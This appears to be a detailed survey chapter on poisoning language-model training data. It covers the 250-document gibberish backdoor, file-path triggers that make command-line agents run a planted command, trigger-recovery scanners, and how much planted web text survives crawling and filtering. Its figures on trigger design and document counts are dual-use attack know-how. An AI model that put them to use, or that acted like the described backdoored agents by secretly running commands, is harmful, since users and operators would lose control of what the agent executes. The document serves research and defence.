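Invisible marks are easier to erase. The marks Li and colleagues used survived six standard cleaning pipelines, but a developer can easily remove them by stripping zero-width characters. *LexiMark* (2025) instead replaces words with rarer synonyms. This leaves no suspicious characters to delete, but it changes the author's wording, which a novelist or newspaper might not accept.

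Outsiders can't tell whether a developer removed a mark to hide something or to clean the data. The test finds nothing in either case, so a negative result isn't evidence that the developer left the text out of training. The rank test limits how often developers are falsely accused, but not how often it fails to detect text that was used. Most of these tests are difficult or impossible without token probabilities, and developers decide whether outsiders can see them.

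Traps can cause problems for other users of web text. Books with traps made up less than 0.04% of CroissantLLM's training tokens, too little to do much harm. But if thousands of publishers added traps, crawlers would collect large amounts of meaningless text, some of it designed to get past the filters that normally remove it. Developers could respond by deleting passages that are similar but not identical, but this would also remove ordinary text that repeats with small changes, such as contracts and song lyrics.

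## The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

A copyright trap works if a model learns to predict it. Planted text can also install a backdoor in a model. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

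In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had measured poisoning as a share. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to plant more documents as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study.

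### Training 72 models

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a short fixed trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers drew these tokens from o200k_base, the OpenAI vocabulary that contains the lottery slogans. A model trained on such documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

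They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated each setup with three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

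### Perplexity as a measure of gibberish

The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of log 2, log 4 and log 8, which is log 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable, while random tokens have a high one.

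Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 openings of ordinary texts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the model's continuations. They considered text clearly degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. High perplexity can also mean that text is merely unusual, but the published samples are plainly gibberish, with unrelated words and symbols from several languages.

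### Results by document count and model size

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded in all of them with 250. The perplexity figures below are approximate values from charts that Anthropic published.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Increase in perplexity at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
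| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about one in every 620,000 tokens in the largest training set. The average is above 900 probably because random tokens, once turned into text, split into more tokens.

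The poisoned documents' share of the training text fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor didn't get weaker. With 250 documents, the backdoor was weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across the four models, ranging from about 355 to 460.

The larger models trained on more clean text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Additional runs isolated the effect of data by training models of the same size on half or twice the usual amount of text. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to rise sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the rise came after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents, again regardless of the amount of clean text.

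### Language switching and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to teach a model a less chaotic behaviour, switching from English to German. They took Pythia-6.9B halfway through its pretraining and continued the training with texts in which German followed a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. As before, success depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had processed.

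The backdoor sometimes required far more than 250 poisoned texts. A model learns from texts in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When the researchers used batches containing only poisoned texts, the backdoor became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 texts. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so packing many poisoned texts into one batch wastes most of them.

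The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced the switch in more than 80% of triggered tests, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

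The researchers also searched for an equation that fits the GPT-3.5 results. If β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset, the share of triggered tests that succeed is roughly

success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this equation, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than in the actual tests, probably because the published constants are rounded. But the ratio between them, which doesn't depend on the constant 0.9, means a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about a sixth. Training settings matter more. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

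### Why a fixed number might be enough

One possible explanation is that clean text almost never shows the trigger followed by normal writing. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, gibberish follows it every time in training, however much clean text is added. If the trigger were instead an ordinary word that occurs once per million tokens, normal writing would follow it 12,000 times in 12 billion tokens of clean text, and 250 poisoned documents would make gibberish follow it about 2% of the time. With 260 billion tokens of clean text, that share would drop to 0.1%.

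Souly and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed about the same when they changed the amount of clean text and kept the model's size fixed. A direct test would add clean documents in which normal writing follows the trigger and check whether the attacker then needs more poisoned ones.

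Training on clean text without the trigger still has some effect on a backdoor, because a model uses the same weights for all text. When Souly and colleagues stopped poisoning Pythia and continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

In some cases, clean data even strengthens a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 5,000 number lists addressed to a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model instructed to answer in German had written them. The Qwen model never answered in German after this training. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists addressed to other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

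In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the training's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 very similar clean examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The equation also implies a minimum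 number of poisoned examples, because with only 100 of them, L can't exceed 1/(1 + 15), or about 0.06, however much clean data there is.

These results support the idea that what matters about clean data is whether it contradicts the backdoor. They may not carry over to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. Replacing all the ordinary lists with general instructions removed the effect. The effect also weakened when batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, there is about one poisoned document per billion tokens, and a batch contains far less text than that.

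### Other behaviours and larger models

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and more complex behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor meant to make the model use a tool without the user's knowledge. A run counted as successful if the behaviour appeared in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

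An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with different sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool. They kept the number of examples, the trigger and the clean data the same, but the attack succeeded in anywhere from 3% to 80% of triggered tests, depending on the set. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one way of writing the documents, and an attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer.

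Evidence from other pretraining experiments is limited. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose training data deliberately included two harmless language-switching triggers. Models of all three sizes learned the triggers, and the larger ones learned them better. But each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, so the result does not show how few would be enough.

It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for today's leading models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Many current models also train on much more text for their size. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40 tokens per parameter, while CroissantLLM, the model in the copyright-trap experiment, trained on about 2,300. If training on clean text gradually removes a backdoor, longer training might have an effect that their experiments were too short to show.

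The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past a crawler and several filters. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty. Someone who could guarantee that one page entered the data could make that page longer, so knowing the exact number of documents needed may not help an attacker much.

### Uncertain survival through post-training

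A backdoor in a pretrained model threatens users only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the model switched language in fewer than 30% of triggered tests. In Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that directly oppose it, as these did. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned a much larger share of the data, had found that gibberish backdoors survived ordinary post-training.

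Results from 2026 also conflict. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* reports that ordinary training by trial and reward can strengthen a backdoor that had seemed inactive.

The effect of model size is just as uncertain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted comments that favoured one of two named things. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. By contrast, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors which make an agent run a planted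 command survived better in larger models. With 2,500 documents, though, their largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Size may have had opposite effects because learning a preference is different from learning to respond to a rare trigger.

### Random text without a trigger

The gibberish in the poisoned documents matters because it always follows the same trigger string. The model can't predict the random tokens, but it can learn that they follow the trigger. Random text with no consistent trigger doesn't teach this association, and a model can tolerate much more of it.

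In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text with random tokens added. When 5% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 0.2%. When 20% was noise, it rose by about 1%, even though 20% is more than 100,000 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the largest model's data. On four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes it rose.

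Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that random text never looks like the beginning of normal text. The model can therefore learn to expect noise after noise without having to change its predictions for ordinary sentences. The model also has little to learn from random tokens, and its loss on them fell very slowly. Noise whose tokens came mostly from a narrow range of the vocabulary was easier to predict and raised the loss on clean text less.

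Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, show that random text can nevertheless make a training run diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and stays high. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setup with 20 random starts, and none of the runs on clean data diverged.

Ru and colleagues had mostly drawn noise from the whole vocabulary, but real noise often repeats a few tokens, as hexadecimal codes do. Zhang and colleagues found that noise made from only five different tokens caused divergence most often. Whether those tokens were common or rare in normal text made little difference. Inserting noise between words was worse than replacing words with it.

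Models with more layers were also more vulnerable. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its data was noise. A 10-layer model with 540 million parameters never diverged at 30% noise and always did at 70%. These experiments used far more noise than a filtered dataset is likely to contain, and spread it through every document.

The researchers traced the failures to attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token affects the current one. In the runs that diverged, some attention scores became extremely large. A standard technique that rescales the numbers used to compute these scores prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. Removing the noise was still better, because models that trained stably on noisy data predicted clean text less well than models trained without the noise.

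Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this gradual loss of quality. If ε is the share of corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is approximately

increase = C × εᵃ

By a simple argument, a should be 2. The best weights for clean data minimize the loss, so a very small change to them barely affects it. A shift proportional to ε then causes damage proportional to ε², so ten times less noise should do a hundred times less harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns some things from rare examples, and training stops before it has fully learned them. Both C and a increased with model size, so a large amount of noise may harm a larger model more, but the damage also shrinks faster as the noise is reduced.

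## A rare Unicode string compared with an ordinary file path as a trigger

The trigger in the 250-document experiment was a short fixed string. Early research on backdoors in language models often used odd words or character sequences as triggers. These can look out of place in a normal request, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers that blend in. Hu and colleagues tested both kinds and found that an ordinary-looking file path worked far better than a run of rare punctuation, although they tested the two on different kinds of request.

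*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that some backdoors survive post-training. It tested four attacks, and three still had a measurable effect after post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. One attack, which makes a model's output useless, survived even at 0.001%. All four affected what a chatbot writes, whereas the newer study tested whether a backdoor can make an agent take an action.

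### The triggers and the poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used 100 billion tokens of text, of which at most 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then post-trained the models only on clean data, first with example answers, then with preference training on safety, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This produced a command-line agent, which turns a plain-language request into a command for the computer to run.

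One trigger was a run of ten rare punctuation marks. The characters are valid and visible, but such a run doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". People who work at a company may type paths like this every day, so an attacker doesn't need to add anything to the agent's input. The experiment used invented paths. With either trigger, the backdoored agent was meant to run an outside program.

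The poisoned documents came in two designs. Some were example conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Each poisoned model was trained on one trigger and one design.

### Success with one attempt and with 32

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 new requests containing its trigger and collected 32 replies to each. They report the share of individual replies that contained the command and the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 replies contained it. They consider the second measure appropriate because a widely used agent receives a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

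The table gives results for models poisoned with prose at the 0.1% rate, measured after all post-training. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Parameters | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
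| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A program searched the replies for the command. A language model then checked a sample of the matches and judged that the command would have worked in 98.5% of those for the path and 93.7% of those for the rare string.

In the largest model, the path was about nine times as successful as the rare string with 32 attempts, and 28 times as successful with one. The ratio is smaller with 32 attempts because the path's success rate is then close to its limit of 100%. The rare string also gained less from the extra attempts than its single-attempt rate would suggest. If every reply had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

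1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

The actual figure was 10.5%. Some requests must therefore have set off the backdoor repeatedly, while most never did.

Results also varied between training runs. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the path's success rate with 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. But in the largest model, the path's lowest success rate (87.9%) was far above the rare string's highest (20.0%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

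Example conversations worked much less well than prose. In the largest model, they produced a success rate of 3.2% for the path and 0.0% for the rare string with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model learns a habit of responding from conversations, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. From prose, it may instead learn a supposed fact that the agent later acts on. If this is right, the more effective documents are also harder to filter, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

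The agent didn't need to have seen the exact path before. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. The model had evidently learned the general pattern of a path containing the company's name.

### Post-training, model size and the number of documents

Clean post-training made these backdoors more effective. Straight after pretraining, the largest model's average success rate with 32 attempts was 30.2% for the path and 0.4% for the rare string. Training on example answers raised these rates to 92.0% and 13.1%, probably because it taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests. Preference training barely changed them. The final stage lowered the rare string's rate slightly and left the path's about the same.

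Attack success rose with model size for both triggers, so Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. However, the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

Reducing the number of poisoned documents sharply weakened the attack. At the 0.1% rate, the training text contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. The table shows results for smaller numbers, counted over 32 attempts, with one training run per row.

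| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
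| 4 billion | File path | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better than the larger one, which conflicts with the pattern for model size. The smaller model trained on less clean text, which may have helped the backdoor. Single runs also seem unreliable, since the rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000.

The researchers tried 250 documents in five runs, covering both triggers, and none of the finished agents ever produced the command. Although 250 documents were enough to teach models to write gibberish, they were evidently not enough for this behaviour. No run tested the path with between 2,500 and about 500,000 documents, so it isn't known how many an attacker would need for a success rate near 90%.

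### Behaviour without the trigger

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, even when the request contained a trigger. Poisoned agents also never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the tasks used to test it, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of replies.

Ordinary capability tests didn't reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The finished agents poisoned with prose chose the correct first word of a command in 67.2% of tests and the whole command in 11.5%. The unpoisoned agent scored 64.6% and 11.9%.

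### Whether the two triggers had an equal chance

The requests containing a path asked for help with setting up software or machines. Such jobs can plausibly involve running an outside program, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. The rare string appeared in tasks unrelated to setup, such as finding files or reading logs. The researchers had removed download and installation tasks from this set because those might set off the backdoor even without the string.

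The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the request. Unpoisoned models never produced the command on the setup requests, so the requests alone don't cause a normal model to produce it. But a poisoned model might have learned to connect the command with setup work in general. Hu and colleagues did not test the poisoned models on setup requests without the path, so their results don't show how much the path itself contributed. A fairer experiment would also put the path into unrelated tasks and the rare string into setup requests.

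The rare string's position doesn't explain its weakness as a trigger. In the main test, the string appeared after the task in a short block of extra text, such as a chat message, and gave 10.5% in the largest model. Inserting it at a random place in the task itself gave a similar 12.5%.

The study is strong evidence that a file path in a setup request can activate a backdoor, but weaker evidence that a path is a better trigger than a rare string in general. Pairing a path with a setup request is still realistic, since people who mention a path on a company machine often want help setting something up.

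### Blocking the action instead of the trigger

Deleting odd characters from an agent's input would block the punctuation trigger but not the file path. Deleting paths as well would make the agent useless for much of its work. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's commands before they run. An operator can restrict the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. None of these measures requires knowing the trigger, but they leave the backdoor in the model. An operator who uses a list or a classifier also has to recognise the harmful command.

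### Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for a trigger using only the model's files. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
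2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs, looks for fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins overlapping ones. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into runs of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each run in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to other prompts.

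For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the score in the third step is

score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is:

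entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is log 4, or about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H falls to about 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers H. The scanner adds penalties to H for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

D measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 entries and a candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.9 to 0.001. That token's contribution falls from about −0.01 to −0.6, which lowers the score.

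### Success rates and missed backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of those 41, or 88%. In three of the five it missed, its top candidate was part of the hateful sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the scanner's second step had already lost the trigger.

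The remaining six models wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one model came close to the threshold. This is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) of raising none on all 13.

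The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. However, an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on models available only through an API, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. The last step also needs a test for each kind of behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws, so in practice they already knew what sort of harm to look for.

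All these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the models with a fixed reply were poisoned, which makes memorisation much easier than poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining collection does. The prose documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues also contained no markers for a user's message, so giving a model those markers might not make it reproduce the documents. The scanner's success rates may therefore not apply to their agents.

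Attackers can also poison post-training data, which is closer to what the scanner was designed for. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run harmful programs. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in an agent without any poisoned text. A model edited this way has no poisoned examples to leak, but advanced AI agents found the unusual edits in its weights.

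### Searching for triggers defined by meaning

Many strings fit the pattern of a file path with a company's name in it. Other backdoors respond to a subject or an attitude, which may have no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked poisoned examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

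Their method compares the suspect model with a second one. They fine-tune a public model, assumed to be clean, until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

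One of the researchers' backdoors responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 out of a perfect 1 for ranking related prompts near the top, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but a trigger far from every test prompt could go unnoticed.

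In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but found other strings that got around the model's safety training.

Testing a list of candidate triggers worked better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it, not that a defender would think to try it. In some models, most random tokens also produced the behaviour, so even ranking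 the trigger first was uninformative.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour and tried to identify a trigger defined by meaning. They succeeded with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A defender may be able to discover some backdoors by guessing only the general category of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of tests. A defender who tried other politicians' names could therefore have discovered the backdoor without guessing Biden. The path trigger might be similar, since it worked on paths the model had never seen, but a defender would still have to test some paths containing the right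 company's name.

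## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

Most text planted on the open web will never reach a model, unlike the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Victoria Graf and four colleagues estimated how much would. Their method, HALFLIFE, follows planted comments through every step between a web page and a training set.

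The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, looked for signs of comment software, and replaced the comments in the stored copies with planted ones. Each was a short question with an answer, together averaging 37.5 words. Nothing was posted to live sites. The researchers then ran the altered pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, the training collection for the open Olmo 3 models. They also set up a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment system, and confirmed that a comment posted there appeared in the extracted text.

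### From a comment section to a training set

The estimate multiplies three shares, each measured on the pages left over from the step before:

share reaching the training set = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that passed all three filters. The result is 0.13%. The table shows how many of a million crawled pages each filter would leave.

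| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The heuristic filters are simple rules that drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filters keep a page only if a classifier gives at least a 65% probability that it is in English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality filter uses another classifier to score the whole page, then compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

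Most of these losses have little to do with the planted comment. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference they do not consider significant. The heuristic and language filters together kept 11.6% of the pages with planted comments. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), similar steps kept about 15% of Dolma 3's whole pool, or 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents. A page with a planted comment is therefore only slightly less likely to survive these steps than an average page. Survival did not significantly improve when the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived.

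### What 250 surviving documents would take

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. This assumes the pages are picked at random from the crawl, and only about 6,500 of them would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider the attack practical because automated commenting can handle either number of pages.

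The estimate of 190,000 attempts could be several times too low. The researchers counted a page as open to planting if it had comments, but many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. If only those pages are usable, the number of attempts rises to about 840,000. Spam filters and moderators would push it higher, but neither is visible in a stored page. The separate count also found more pages with comments in 100 archive files than the main estimate scanned in 200. The two counts must have used different samples or definitions, so the 3.4% is uncertain too.

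The simulation put comments into pages that Common Crawl had already stored, but a real comment has to appear before the crawler's next visit and still be there when it arrives. The estimate is also based on only one crawler and one set of filters. Companies that build commercial models may use others, which they don't publish. An attacker who studied an open pipeline might do better than the average by choosing sites carefully, although the study did not test this.

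The number 250 may not apply to comments either. The poisoned documents in that experiment were far longer than a planted comment, which is a few dozen words on a page about something else. Also, 250 documents were too few to make an agent run a planted command. The estimate gives the number of planted comments that would reach a training set, but not the number a given attack needs.

### Rewriting as a filter

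Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text, using the four kinds of attack from the 2024 study of persistent pretraining poisoning. For each kind, they planted text in more than 250 pages that had passed every filter. They then split each page into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

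| Planted text | Pages | What had to survive | Share surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | Trigger and garbled answer | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | 310 | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed the unreadable strings but kept about two thirds of the claims. In the third attack, the harmful answer survived on 70.0% of pages, but the trigger usually didn't. A model trained on those pages would still learn from the harmful text but wouldn't learn to connect it to a trigger.

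With rewriting added, it would take about 16 million attempts, instead of 190,000, for 250 pages of random characters to survive. For the company claims, the number rises only to about 290,000. A developer who trains on the original pages alongside the rewritten ones loses this protection.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that triggers tied to a text's subject or answer format can survive paraphrasing. The prose that taught agents to associate a file path with a command might also survive, since it contains no odd characters, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

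### Why advertisements failed as a route

Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on thousands of sites they don't own. Graf and colleagues found that this content almost never becomes part of the page's text in Common Crawl, because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

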